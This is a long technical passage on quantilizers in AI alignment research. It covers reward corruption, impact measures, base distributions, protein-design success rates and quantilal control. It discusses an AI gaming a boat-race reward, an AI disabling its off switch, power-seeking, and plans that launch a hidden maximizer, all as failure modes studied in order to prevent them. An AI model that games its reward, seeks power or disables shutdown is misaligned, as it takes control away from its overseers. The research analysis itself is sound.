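The results of Everitt and colleagues' grid experiment roughly match a uniform choice. Choosing uniformly among the corrupt tile and g goal tiles gives 0.9g/(g + 1) on average, which is 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. At the lowest threshold, the measured averages were 0.38, 0.59 and 0.74. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 to 0.43, because the system settles on one tile and stays there. In some runs it chose the corrupt tile and got almost nothing.

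Another system in the experiment randomized its individual moves, favoring those with higher estimated rewards. Its true reward averaged between 0.03 and 0.11, because it still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. So in this experiment, randomizing over states worked much better than randomizing over actions.

Everitt and colleagues speculate that their approach would also help in a boat-racing game where an AI learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Circling earned only about 20% more points than winning the race, so a quantilizer could give up about 20% of its score and choose among many winning strategies.

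Whether the strawberry task is like this depends on how many of the high-scoring outcomes are harmful. Everitt and colleagues assume that corrupt states are few. Turner and Tadepalli's result gives reason to doubt this for powerful systems, because seeking power opens up many more outcomes, and some ways of seeking it are dangerous. The two theorems are consistent, but designers who want to rely on Everitt and colleagues' theorem need evidence about the share of harmful outcomes.

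They can't get that evidence from the score alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that without some assumption about corruption, any system's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible system. For every world with true rewards r, there is another with true rewards 1 − r in which the system sees the same displayed rewards, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other.

In most tasks a system can't earn reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose a whole policy, meaning a rule for acting in every state. Choosing uniformly among high-scoring policies runs into the problem already described for actions and plans, since many of them may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this:

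1. Estimate how much reward every policy gets from every state.
2. Find separate groups of states, each of which supplies some policy with an average reward of at least δ, with every state in the group contributing at least an equal share of δ.
3. Pick one state at random from all the groups together, and follow the policy that belongs to its group.

A policy that draws its reward from many states is therefore more likely to be chosen than one that depends on a single state. If there are c corrupt states and the groups contain m states in total, the expected true reward per step is at least δ(1 − c/m). The guarantee is weak when the system must spend most of its time traveling between rewarding states. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is also impractical because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

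For the strawberry task, this would mean choosing among results instead of ways of reaching them, so a thousand ways to fool the microscope would no longer count a thousand times. But someone still has to decide when two results are different, since a fooled microscope can coexist with countless arrangements of everything else in the laboratory.

### Short descriptions

Designers could also favor simple options, which requires no information about people. They would represent each option as a program and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If they choose a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. To draw an option, the system flips a fair coin for each bit until it has a complete program, then runs it. It needs a time limit because some programs never finish.

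A uniform distribution over actions can become very similar. If the robot can reach a keyboard, some random action sequences type a working program and then switch the robot off. The remaining commands then have no effect, so a program of ℓ bits has a probability of roughly 2^(−ℓ).

An argument published online in 2021 shows that quantilizing over short descriptions is nearly the same as optimizing perfectly with a limited amount of output. Let q = 2^(−n). The argument has two halves:

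1. **The quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer.** Let x be the best option that has a description of at most n bits. Its probability under γ is at least 2^(−n), which is q. So x and the options that score at least as well fill the whole top fraction, and the quantilizer must pick one of them.
2. **The limited optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer.** A short pseudo-random program can produce a long list of options in about the proportions that γ gives them. Roughly one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. It takes about n bits to write down that entry's position, plus some constant number of bits c for the program that generates the list. A perfect optimizer that may use n + c bits can therefore pick this entry or something better.

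Apart from the constant, the quantilizer matches a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. This is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for the one-in-a-million q that the strawberry task might require. The argument's conclusion was that quantilizers were a failure, because researchers at MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and weren't satisfied with it.

That conclusion is too broad, because the risk depends on what the bits select. In an example from one reply, people use a joystick to make coffee with a remote-controlled robot. A quantilizer that keeps the best quarter of their attempts is like an imitator of those people that receives only two bits from a superintelligence. Those two bits can do little more than pick the best of about four ordinary attempts. Twenty bits that select a computer program are much more worrying, since a short program can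 start a process of any size.

Safety therefore depends on whether harmless solutions have shorter descriptions than dangerous ones. Suppose a detailed and harmless tissue-growing procedure takes 20,000 bits to write down, while a program that searches for the best plan and carries it out takes 3,000. The search program is then 2^17,000 times as likely under γ. At q = 2⁻²⁰, the quantilizer would almost never choose the search program or grow a strawberry. If q were small enough for it to succeed, it would nearly always choose the search program and so launch a maximizer.

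These lengths are invented, but the difference between them is plausible, because a detailed plan has to contain the new technology, while a search program only needs a way of finding it. The constant c is another reason not to rely on a small number of bits. It could easily be several hundred bits, which would matter far more than the 20 bits that come from q. Because c also depends on the programming language, designers could try to choose a language in which dangerous programs are long, but they would first need to know which programs are dangerous.

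Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, makes a much stronger claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Bensinger thinks that if a plan were drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length, and we knew only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The essay's example of such a goal is a fast-running emulation of a whole human brain, but copying a strawberry cell by cell may be ambitious enough.

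One commenter mostly agreed, but only because such plans would typically be something like "run this program on your computers, then do what it says", where the program would produce an extremely intelligent AI. The commenter thought this made the argument look circular and said such strange spaces of plans give poor intuitions about real AI systems. Bensinger replied that how a plan becomes deadly matters less than the fact that most short, successful plans do.

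Another commenter doubted that deadly plans would dominate. A plan to take over the world may have many successful variations, but it may also be much more complicated than a plan that just does the job, and its extra length would make it less likely to be sampled. This objection seems reasonable, but nobody has measured these lengths. The complaint about real AI systems is weaker here, because a quantilizer with this γ would sample from exactly the distribution that Bensinger describes. The designers would need good evidence that the harmless plans are shorter, which they don't currently have.

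### Low impact

In 2019 a commenter in a discussion of quantilizers suggested assigning higher probability to actions with less impact. They hoped this would produce a mild optimizer that was explicitly low-impact and didn't need complicated models of humans.

The suggestion used a measure of impact from attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that Turner introduced and describes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). AUP rewards an agent for its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Let Vᵢ(a) be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The impact of a is then

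D(a) = Σᵢ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(∅)|.

Gains and losses in ability both count. Spilling paint makes any goal that involves a clean floor harder for a robot to achieve, and seizing a factory makes many goals easier. Measuring changes in ability avoids some of the problems that the draft specification had with measuring physical distance. For example, a twitching thumb moves every atom slightly but leaves the agent's abilities almost unchanged.

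Turner found that agents behaved cautiously and still did their tasks even when the auxiliary goals were random and carried no information about what the designers wanted. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to achieve random goals will also preserve its ability to achieve the right one. AUP worked in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, where it added little computation and didn't reduce performance on the task.

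One simple way to turn this measure into a base distribution is to make γ(a) proportional to e^(−βD(a)), where a larger β penalizes impact more heavily. Consider three auxiliary goals and two actions, with each ability on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Action | Stack glassware | Heat the room | Collect copper | Impact D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Run an incubator | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
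| Build a machine that builds more machines | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.75 |

With β = 10, running the incubator is about 30 million times as likely as building the machine. This counteracts the problem Turner and Tadepalli identified by penalizing the system for gaining options.

But the formula gives weights to individual actions, so the number of variants still matters. If there are a billion ways to build the machine for every way to run the incubator, γ again makes the machine more likely, by a factor of about 30. The designers therefore have to combine the impact weights with another distribution, such as one over short descriptions, which brings back part of that distribution's problem.

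Another participant asked what advantage this had over subtracting the penalty from the score. The commenter answered that the system would also be mild internally, which might prevent it from creating other optimizers. The commenter hadn't yet thought enough about how the system would behave.

A flawed impact measure may do less harm in a quantilizer than in a maximizer. A maximizer that subtracts an impact penalty from its score will tend to exploit harmful options whose impact the measure underestimates. If such options have a total probability of one in 100,000 under the base distribution γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one with probability at most one in a thousand. This advantage disappears if the task requires a q of one in a million.

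Measuring impact this way brings back some of the specification problem, though less than a list of forbidden side effects would. The designers must choose the auxiliary goals, the period over which to measure ability, and the value of β. Turner's dissertation also describes the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its real objective only later, and the AI prepares by keeping a range of plausible objectives achievable. A human-blind AI doesn't know which objectives people are likely to have, so it would have to use random physical ones. Very few of these would depend on a person's health, so a slow poison that harmed the laboratory staff might have almost no measured impact.

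AUP also gives almost no penalty for disabling the off switch if the AI has no idea that anyone might use it, because the AI then expects to keep its abilities either way. An AI that expects its operators to switch it off will see that disabling the switch greatly increases its later abilities, so AUP penalizes that action heavily.

The strawberry task creates a further conflict, because a system that learns to assemble living tissue also becomes much more able to do other things. The designs most likely to work are therefore among the least likely under γ. A lower β would raise p, but also the probability of dangerous designs that give the system similar abilities. Turner says the dissertation doesn't offer a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

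### What would happen anyway

The last proposal sets γ to the system's forecast of what would happen if it did nothing. The system then tries to bring about an outcome from the top fraction q of that forecast, so it makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it would have been anyway. This is appealing because the designers already live with the risks the world has without the system.

Those risks may still be too large to multiply. If a laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in ten. With q at one in a million, the guarantee would allow any disaster that already had at least a one-in-a-million chance.

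The method suits jobs that often succeed without intervention. If an incubator stays at the right temperature on 30% of nights without help, a system can aim for 95% with q at about 0.32, and hidden costs can at most roughly triple. By contrast, a cell-by-cell copy of a strawberry has almost no chance of appearing on the plate without help. If one did appear, the most likely explanation would be that another laboratory or AI had invented the technology. Even where success is possible, a quantilizer that stays close to the expected course of events will tend to miss good long-term results that are unlikely without its help.

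The designers also have to decide how much detail an outcome includes. If it includes only the plate, the guarantee doesn't cover harm anywhere else. If it includes every atom, the system can hardly act, because even a log file of its actions would never exist in a world where it did nothing. The designers must therefore choose which differences to ignore, and that again requires judging which side effects matter.

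Forecasting what would happen in the laboratory without the system also involves people, even if the forecast describes only physical objects. Whether the strawberries are still on the plate tomorrow depends on whether somebody eats them. The room temperature depends on who opens the door, and the incubator temperature depends on whether a technician notices a fault. The operators will also react if the system does nothing, probably by trying to repair it. A model that predicts these outcomes correctly is predicting human behavior, so it contains a human model even if it has no concept of a person.

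The designers could treat people as a source of noise and record, for example, only that the door opens about twelve times an hour during the day. This record reveals much less about people than a detailed forecast, and it would be hard to use for manipulation. But it is still a small human model, and it leaves out the unusual reactions that matter most in an emergency. Alternatively, the designers could forecast only the inside of a sealed chamber for a few hours. People would hardly affect this forecast, but it would contain no information about what happens outside, and it would show only the first strawberry starting to rot inside the chamber.

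| Base distribution | Computable without a human model? | Reason to expect a small average hidden cost? | Likely to succeed at the strawberry task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over actions or outcomes | Yes, once the designers have listed the actions or divided up the outcomes | For actions, yes, because most achieve nothing. For outcomes, only if harmful ones are rare, which is doubtful | Almost never, so q must be tiny |
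| Weighted toward short descriptions | Yes, with a time limit on programs | Most short programs do nothing useful or harmful, but the successful ones may be mostly dangerous | Very rarely, and probably through a program that searches for a plan |
| Weighted toward low impact | Yes, with random physical goals, though it then overlooks harm to people and attempts at shutdown | Some, since it disfavors gains in power, but it depends on the measure and on how many variants each option has | Rarely, because the necessary technology itself has a large impact |
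| What would happen if the system did nothing | Only in a sealed space or over a short time | Yes, relative to the risks people already live with, but a small q multiplies those risks | Practically never |

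## Selecting among designs instead of actions

All four of these base distributions have to cover everything a system might do. A narrower system would output a design instead of taking actions, such as a protein sequence, a material's composition or a drawing of a machine part, and people would decide whether to make it. The base distribution γ then has to cover only one kind of object, and developers can learn it from natural proteins, known crystals or physical simulations, which contain very little information about people.

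Unlike an action, a design does nothing until somebody builds it. Engineers can make a small amount of the product, test it in a sealed chamber and throw it away. A narrow design format also rules out many disasters. A chain of 100 amino acids can't contain a program that searches for plans, so such a program has zero probability under γ, and a quantilizer can't raise a probability of zero. The finished object can still do harm. The software that ranks the designs also runs on real computers, so this argument assumes that the software can do nothing except rank them.

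### Generating proteins and filtering them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Their order largely determines what shape the chain folds into and what it sticks to. A generative model trained on known proteins learns which sequences and shapes are typical and can then produce new ones. Many current models design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. With *Latent-X* (2025), the user specifies the target and the patch on it that the binder should touch. The model generates a structure atom by atom, software filters the results, and a laboratory tests the designs that pass.

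This is close to quantilizing. The generative model supplies γ, the filter supplies the proxy score, and q is the share of designs that pass. The score often comes from a structure predictor such as AlphaFold, which predicts how the two proteins fit together and how reliable that prediction is. The selection can be strict. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* describes a search for binders to a protein found on myeloma cells. The researchers generated 20,000–30,000 structures with one of their two methods. A laboratory that tests 20 designs out of 20,000 has a q of 0.001. The guarantee for that q holds only if the laboratory then uses one of the 20 at random instead of always using the highest-scoring one.

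Filters make mistakes, which earlier calculations with a perfect score left out. *ProtDBench* (2026) compares filters with laboratory results and reports their precision, the share of accepted designs that really bind, and their recall, the share of real binders that they accept. If p is the share of all designs that bind, then

precision = recall × p/q.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 designs bind, and a filter accepts 200 designs, including 60 of the binders. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.01/0.02, or 30%. A perfect filter could reach the same precision with q at about 0.033, which would lower the limit on hidden costs from 50 times γ's average to 30 times. Reaching the same success rate with a worse filter is therefore more dangerous.

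Some popular methods don't use a base distribution in this way. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft starts from a random sequence and repeatedly changes it to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that it will bind. It then redesigns the parts away from the contact surface and checks the result with a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins. The first stage is plain maximization, and nothing limits how unusual the sequence can become. It still often works, and *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* gives BindCraft's reported success rates as 10–100%, depending on the target. People can optimize hard when the likely failure is a protein that doesn't bind, because an inexpensive binding test will detect it. But that test won't detect other harms, which a quantilizer's cap is meant to limit.

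The same approach works for crystals, where a model learns typical compositions and arrangements of atoms, and for machine parts, where designers can generate shapes and simulate the loads on them. None of these models needs to predict people. Protein databases show which proteins scientists chose to study, often because of a disease, but that information would hardly help a system produce designs that merely look good to reviewers.

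### How the source of γ changes q

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats the choice of a base distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. Protein design is one of the few areas where people have measured how often draws from different distributions succeed.

The simplest distribution gives every sequence the same probability. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80 amino acids, and Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak sampled 6 × 10¹² of them for *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They attached each protein to the RNA that encoded it so that they could identify and copy the ones they kept. They then selected proteins that stuck to ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein. The experiment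 was in effect a quantilizer with an extremely small q that scored proteins by their actual binding to ATP.

Four in 6 × 10¹² is one in 1.5 × 10¹². Szostak's estimate, quoted by ASBMB Today, is about one in 10¹¹, probably higher because this kind of selection loses many working proteins. Some of the proteins selected early also seem to have held the ATP with their attached RNA, which would make binding by the protein alone rarer. One in 10¹¹ is therefore a rough figure, but an error of a factor of ten would not change the conclusion much.

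Learned knowledge of proteins helps a great deal, because random chains rarely even fold into well-ordered, soluble shapes, according to *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase*. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* says that older computer methods generally had success rates below 1% or 0.01%, depending on the target. *PXDesign* reports that for six of seven targets, 17–82% of its designs bound tightly, and *SeedProteo* (2025) reports 70–80% on two targets. In one *BoltzGen* test, 7 of 29 short chains bound the protein RagC.

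These targets are proteins, which have more surface for a binder to hold than a small molecule like ATP. For small molecules, the website Live in the Future reports 4 binders from 9,024 designs in 2024, and 5 from 6 designs in 2026 with a method called NISE. With only six designs tested, NISE's true success rate could easily be below half.

The table converts these rates into p/0.95, the largest q that allows a 95% chance of success from one choice. This assumes the score ranks designs perfectly, so a real filter would need a smaller q.

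| Source of designs | Success rate p | Largest q | Limit on hidden costs, as a multiple of γ's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences, Keefe and Szostak | 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 95 billion | 95 billion |
| Older methods, hard protein targets | 0.01% | 0.00011 | 9,500 |
| Older methods, easier protein targets | 1% | 0.011 | 95 |
| Small molecules in 2024 | 0.044% | 0.00047 | 2,100 |
| *PXDesign*, lowest of the six | 17% | 0.18 | 5.6 |
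| *BoltzGen*, RagC | 24% | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| *SeedProteo*, lower rate | 70% | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| *PXDesign*, highest of the six | 82% | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Small molecules with NISE | 83% | 0.88 | 1.1 |

A multiplier of 1.4 applies only if γ is the set of designs that reached the laboratory, and those designs have usually passed a filter already. Suppose a model generates 20,000 designs, a filter passes 20, and 14 of those bind. Among the 20 that passed, p is 0.7. If none of the rejected designs would have bound, p for the unfiltered model is 0.0007, and the multiplier is about 1,400.

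The right figure depends on where the evidence of safety comes from. If people have made and used many filtered designs without harm, the designers can count from the filtered set. They have to count from natural proteins if their confidence rests on those, and the generative model's distribution already differs somewhat from that of natural proteins.

Retraining hides the same kind of shift. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described retraining a model on its own outputs so that its ordinary outputs improve over time. If developers keep the best half of the outputs each round and retrain on them perfectly, ten rounds can make a design 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it was at the start. The last model might then need no filter, so its q would be 1, which looks safe but leaves out the earlier selection.

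Some headline rates also count targets instead of designs, and a rate per target can't replace p. *BoltzGen* found tight binders for 66% of nine new targets, testing at most 15 designs for each. NVIDIA's Proteina-Complexa found binders for 68% of 127 targets from more than a million designs, according to Rosetta Commons' *Next Generation Generative Model Unlocks de novo Designs at Scale* (2026). If each project had divided its designs evenly among equally hard targets, about 7% of designs would have worked in the first case and about 0.014% in the second, giving multipliers of roughly 14 and 6,600. These figures are only illustrations, because real targets differ a great deal in difficulty.

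The limit on harm is the multiplier times γ's average harm, so a more dangerous γ can give a better guarantee if its designs succeed much more often. Suppose a random sequence is seriously harmful once in 10¹² draws, and a design from a learned model once in 1,000. Each draw from the learned model is then a billion times more likely to be seriously harmful. But if 70% of its designs work, the limit on the chance of harm after selection is about 0.14%, compared with 9.5% for random sequences.

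A laboratory that tests unfiltered designs is still selecting among them. At a success rate of 17%, testing 17 designs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. But drawing designs until one passes a test is equivalent to quantilizing with q = p, so hidden harm can still be up to 1/0.17, or 5.9, times γ's average. The test is a far better score than AlphaFold's confidence, but it protects people only from the harms it measures. Laboratories can add tests for other harms, such as killing cells, which is an advantage over a system that acts directly.

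### Exploiting a score within a narrow domain

Even a search limited to proteins can find and exploit a predictor's errors. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested binders as evidence that a predictor's confidence identifies successful designs with low precision. It also cites work on deliberately chosen mutations for which AlphaFold and a similar model, ESMFold, failed to predict realistic changes in structure and gave misleading confidence scores. A method like BindCraft, which changes sequences to increase the predictor's confidence, could produce such sequences without anyone intending it.

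Weak searches may not reveal the problem. A filter could do well on 100 designs and fail on the best of a billion, which is the kind of sudden failure Demski and Garrabrant warn about.

One success also doesn't show that a method works on other targets. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports using BindCraft without retraining to design short amino-acid chains. BindCraft found binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5. Its designs for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface, which is important in cancer treatment, showed no detectable binding.

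A second model is less useful as a check if both models learned from the same data. Some protein generators train partly on structures that AlphaFold predicted, so its mistakes can enter both γ and the score. The variety of designs also matters. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) counts unique successes because earlier generators often produced the same binder repeatedly. If half of γ's probability falls on one binder, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may choose it every time. The cap still holds, but choosing at random offers no further protection if that binder has a hidden defect.

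In an example from materials science, the test itself was unreliable. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. They estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements randomly share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had assumed perfectly ordered crystals.

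The reported success rate of 71% would have allowed a q of about 0.74 and a multiplier of 1.3. If none of the compounds was new, the experiment gives no evidence that any q would work. In the same year, Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them the most stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined these predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. GNoME's score measured stability, and a stable crystal can easily be useless.

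Taylor and colleagues discuss a general version of this problem under the name "conservative concepts". Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. If it looks for the cheapest object that fits the concept, it may make an absurdly tiny screwdriver. If its concept is too strict, it will accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has already seen. A quantilizer could be a reasonable compromise, since tiny screwdrivers are rare under a distribution learned from real ones. But the distribution has to assign accurate probabilities to unusual objects, and Taylor and colleagues warn that networks that compress examples into a few important features may also accept strange objects.

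### Common in nature does not mean harmless

Human behavior is a reassuring base distribution partly because people avoid harming one another, but evolution did not select proteins to be harmless. Castor beans produce ricin and some soil bacteria produce botulinum toxin, and a model trained on natural sequences would score both toxins as very ordinary proteins. Both also start by attaching to molecules on the surface of a cell, which is what binder designers select for.

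Suppose one design in 10,000 from a natural-looking γ is toxic, and one in 100 binds a receptor on human nerve cells. If all the toxic designs are among the binders, 1% of the binders are toxic, so selecting binders raises the risk a hundredfold, the maximum under the guarantee. Another reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* thought an unsafe training distribution was a more serious problem than the statistical drawbacks of filtering, which seems right for proteins.

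Designers can remove known toxins from the training data and test new proteins on cells. An AI without models of people can help with this, because modeling a human cell doesn't require modeling a mind. The AI can't judge why somebody wants a protein that blocks nerve signals, so people have to control who may ask for one.

A binding score also does not measure less dramatic harms. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examines designed proteins that bind the virus SARS-CoV-2. The trade-off is between sticking to the target and sticking to one another. A system that scores only binding to the target does not penalize proteins that clump together.

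### Limiting impact in a chosen domain

Taylor's original paper also describes targeted-impact quantilization, which seems to suit design work. In MIRI's summary, the designers require the system to have low impact in a restricted domain they specify, rather than overall. They hope to get more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in costs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses confusion about where the improvement comes from, because the method seems to end with the same condition, and so the same algorithm, as ordinary quantilizing.

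The following reconstruction shows one way to get an improvement. Let f(x) be the features of design x that matter in the protected domain, and suppose that the hidden cost depends only on those features. The system then needs to cap the probability of each set of features y, and not of each design:

P(f(x) = y) ≤ γ(f(x) = y)/q.

The expected hidden cost is still at most 1/q times γ's average, by the same proof as before. But among designs with the same features, the system may take the highest-scoring one.

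Suppose a protein consists of one of 100 frames and one of 10,000 binding surfaces, and γ makes all million combinations equally likely. An ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100,000 designs. The targeted version picks at random from the ten most promising frames and pairs each with its best surface. If harm depends only on the frame, both versions can raise expected harm to at most ten times its level under γ, and the targeted version gets a much better score. But if harm depends on the surface, the targeted version could raise expected harm by a factor of up to 100,000, because it makes each of its ten designs that much more likely than under γ.

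The binding surface probably determines whether a protein is toxic, so it would be a bad place to relax the cap. The designers have to know which features can cause harm, and quantilizing was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. They could instead protect everything outside a sealed test chamber and let the system optimize freely for what happens inside. This is sensible for an experiment, but the protection ends when somebody takes the protein out of the chamber and manufactures it.

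Armstrong and Levinstein would instead keep an AI's impact low everywhere and make a targeted loophole for one intended effect, because people usually have a clearer idea of the benefit they want than of all the harms they want to avoid. Their approach is more cautious than Taylor's because an effect the designers forget stays restricted, whereas under Taylor's it has no protection. But their approach still needs a general measure of impact, which nobody has managed to define.

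### Parts for a strawberry

Design work makes each clause of the strawberry specification easier, at least when the AI designs one part at a time. Engineers can write down and test a result such as "binds this type of plant cell but not that one". The only side effects to consider are those the part has once it exists. The AI can easily stop, since it outputs a file and finishes, but people still have to be able to stop whatever they build from that file.

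Useful parts might include binders that recognize one type of cell and hold it in place, enzymes that loosen or join cell walls, and new materials that support the tissue while it grows. If a fifth of the designs for such a part work, hidden costs are limited to about five times their average under γ, compared with 950,000 times when one complete procedure in a million works. The lower limit applies to each part separately, and a strawberry would need many parts.

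The parts don't determine where the cells go. Somebody has to decide which parts to order, position millions of cells to within a few micrometers, and keep the first ones alive while adding the rest. If a second AI plans the assembly, it needs a base distribution over plans, and all the difficulties with choosing actions return.

The designers could also ask for the whole assembly machine as a single design, but they would need a much broader format than the one that made small designs safe. A format that can describe a machine for building living tissue can probably also describe machines that copy themselves, and if the machine needs a control program, the design can contain a planner. Dangerous options would no longer have zero probability, and nobody has a large collection of tissue-building machines to learn from about which ones are ordinary.

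That leaves people to plan the assembly, as they do in laboratories now. They would notice many side effects that no specification mentions, and an AI that knows nothing about people would be unlikely to tailor its parts to win their approval. But the strawberry task was meant to represent work that people can't supervise step by step, and with this approach they would do most of it themselves. Better parts would shorten the project that might take a thousand people a hundred years, though nobody knows how much of that time would go into making parts rather than working out how to assemble them.

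## Long projects, successor systems and stopping

If an AI rather than people plans the assembly, it has to make a long series of choices, but the limit on hidden harm covers only a single choice. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of its options can raise expected harm at most tenfold. Over 20 such choices, the limit depends on how the harms from each step combine.

### Twenty steps at q = 0.1

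Suppose that each step does its own harm, whatever happens in the other steps. Growing 20 separate tissue cultures might be like this if the only danger is that mold ruins one of them. Let cₜ be the hidden cost of step t. The limit applies to each step, so

E_Q[c₁ + … + c₂₀] ≤ E_γ[c₁]/q + … + E_γ[c₂₀]/q = 10 × E_γ[c₁ + … + c₂₀].

If 20 ordinary steps do 20 units of harm in total, 20 selected steps do at most 200. The limit stays at ten times the ordinary harm however many steps there are.

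Suppose that harm depends on the whole sequence. The quantilizer can make each choice ten times as likely as it is under γ, so it can make a particular sequence of 20 choices 10²⁰ times as likely. The limit on expected harm is then 10²⁰ times the expected harm under γ.

The worst case can result from ordinary choices. Suppose that one option in ten at each step installs slightly more automated equipment than necessary, and that these options have the best scores. The equipment is harmless until all 20 additions are in place, when it can run the laboratory without supervision. This happens in one project in 10²⁰ under γ, but in every project with a quantilizer at q = 0.1.

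Most harms probably fall somewhere in between. For example, two cleaning agents that are safe separately may give off a poisonous gas together. If the options at each step don't depend on earlier choices, the limit depends on how many steps have to combine to do the harm:

| Steps that combine to do the harm | Limit on hidden costs, as a multiple of γ's average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 |
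| 20 | 10²⁰ |

To keep the limit at ten for every kind of harm, the designers would have to set q at about 0.89 for each step, so the system would discard only the worst 11% of its options. Keeping the better half at every step would raise the limit to 2²⁰, or about a million. One commenter on quantilizers wrote that a chain of 100 actions at the 99th percentile is not a policy at the 99th percentile, and that it quickly leads to situations that rarely occur under γ.

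The base distribution γ can also change during a project. At step 12, it describes what usually follows the first 11 choices. If those choices were unusual, the designers have little evidence about how harmful the usual continuation is. The silent teaching agent that Cohen and colleagues trained benefited from this effect.

### Selecting a whole plan

The designers could avoid compounding by treating a 20-step plan as one option. The system then selects only once, and the limit is 1/q however the steps combine. But this works badly when a project consists of many similar steps. MIRI mentions that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games, where a system faces the same kind of choice repeatedly.

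Suppose, for example, that the scores of single steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a plan's score is their sum. Over 20 steps, selecting from the top tenth at each step gives an average total of about 35. Selecting from the top tenth of whole plans gives only about 7.8, because good and bad steps mostly cancel out, even in the best plans. Over 10,000 steps, whole-plan selection raises the average score per step by less than 0.02, so the system does hardly better than γ.

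One solution, which Taylor explored, is to assume that the games are independent and that scores and hidden costs add up across them. Step-by-step selection then keeps its limit of 1/q. This assumption matters more than the method of selection. Suppose instead that a project works only if all 20 steps succeed, and that each step succeeds half the time under γ. A whole plan then works about once in a million tries, the rate assumed earlier for the strawberry task.

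If the score is perfect, a system that selects whole 20-step plans at q = 2⁻²⁰ picks only plans in which every step works. A system that selects each step at q = 0.5 produces the same distribution of plans. Either system at most doubles the harms if they are separate, but could increase them about a million times if they combine. Describing the project as 20 mild selections instead of one severe one doesn't make it safer.

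### Quantilal control

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to projects in which each choice affects the next. The method, called quantilal control, uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the system's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and later rewards usually count for less.

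Kosoy assumes that each state s has an unknown penalty P(s) ≥ 0, and that the total hidden cost is the sum of the penalties of the states the system passes through, weighted over time in the same way as the rewards. The designers know only that the average penalty is at most 1 under a trusted reference policy σ, which takes the place of γ. A quantilal policy is one with the best guaranteed result across all penalties that satisfy this limit.

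Let Z_π(s) be the weighted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and let R be the reward. Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy maximizes

E_Zπ[R] − η × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where η determines how heavily hidden costs count. The ratio is the largest factor by which the system increases the time spent in any state. It corresponds to 1/q, but it covers the whole project and so doesn't multiply from step to step.

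For example, suppose that under σ a laboratory is idle 90% of the time, grows tissue slowly 9% of the time and grows it quickly 1% of the time. These states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and η is 0.05.

| Policy | Average reward | Largest increase in any state | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow σ | 0.11 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Quick growth 10% of the time, slow growth 90% | 1.10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Quick growth all the time | 2.00 | 100 | −3.00 |

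The middle policy is the best of all possible mixtures, and it is what an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose from σ's states. In a real laboratory, that mixture may be unreachable because quick growth might require hours of preparation. The system then has to find the best mixture that some policy can achieve, which it usually can't do just by keeping a top fraction of states.

Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy can always depend on just the time and the current state, and on the state alone if the weights shrink by a constant factor at each step. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. If σ also depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value approaches a limit as the system gives more weight to the distant future.

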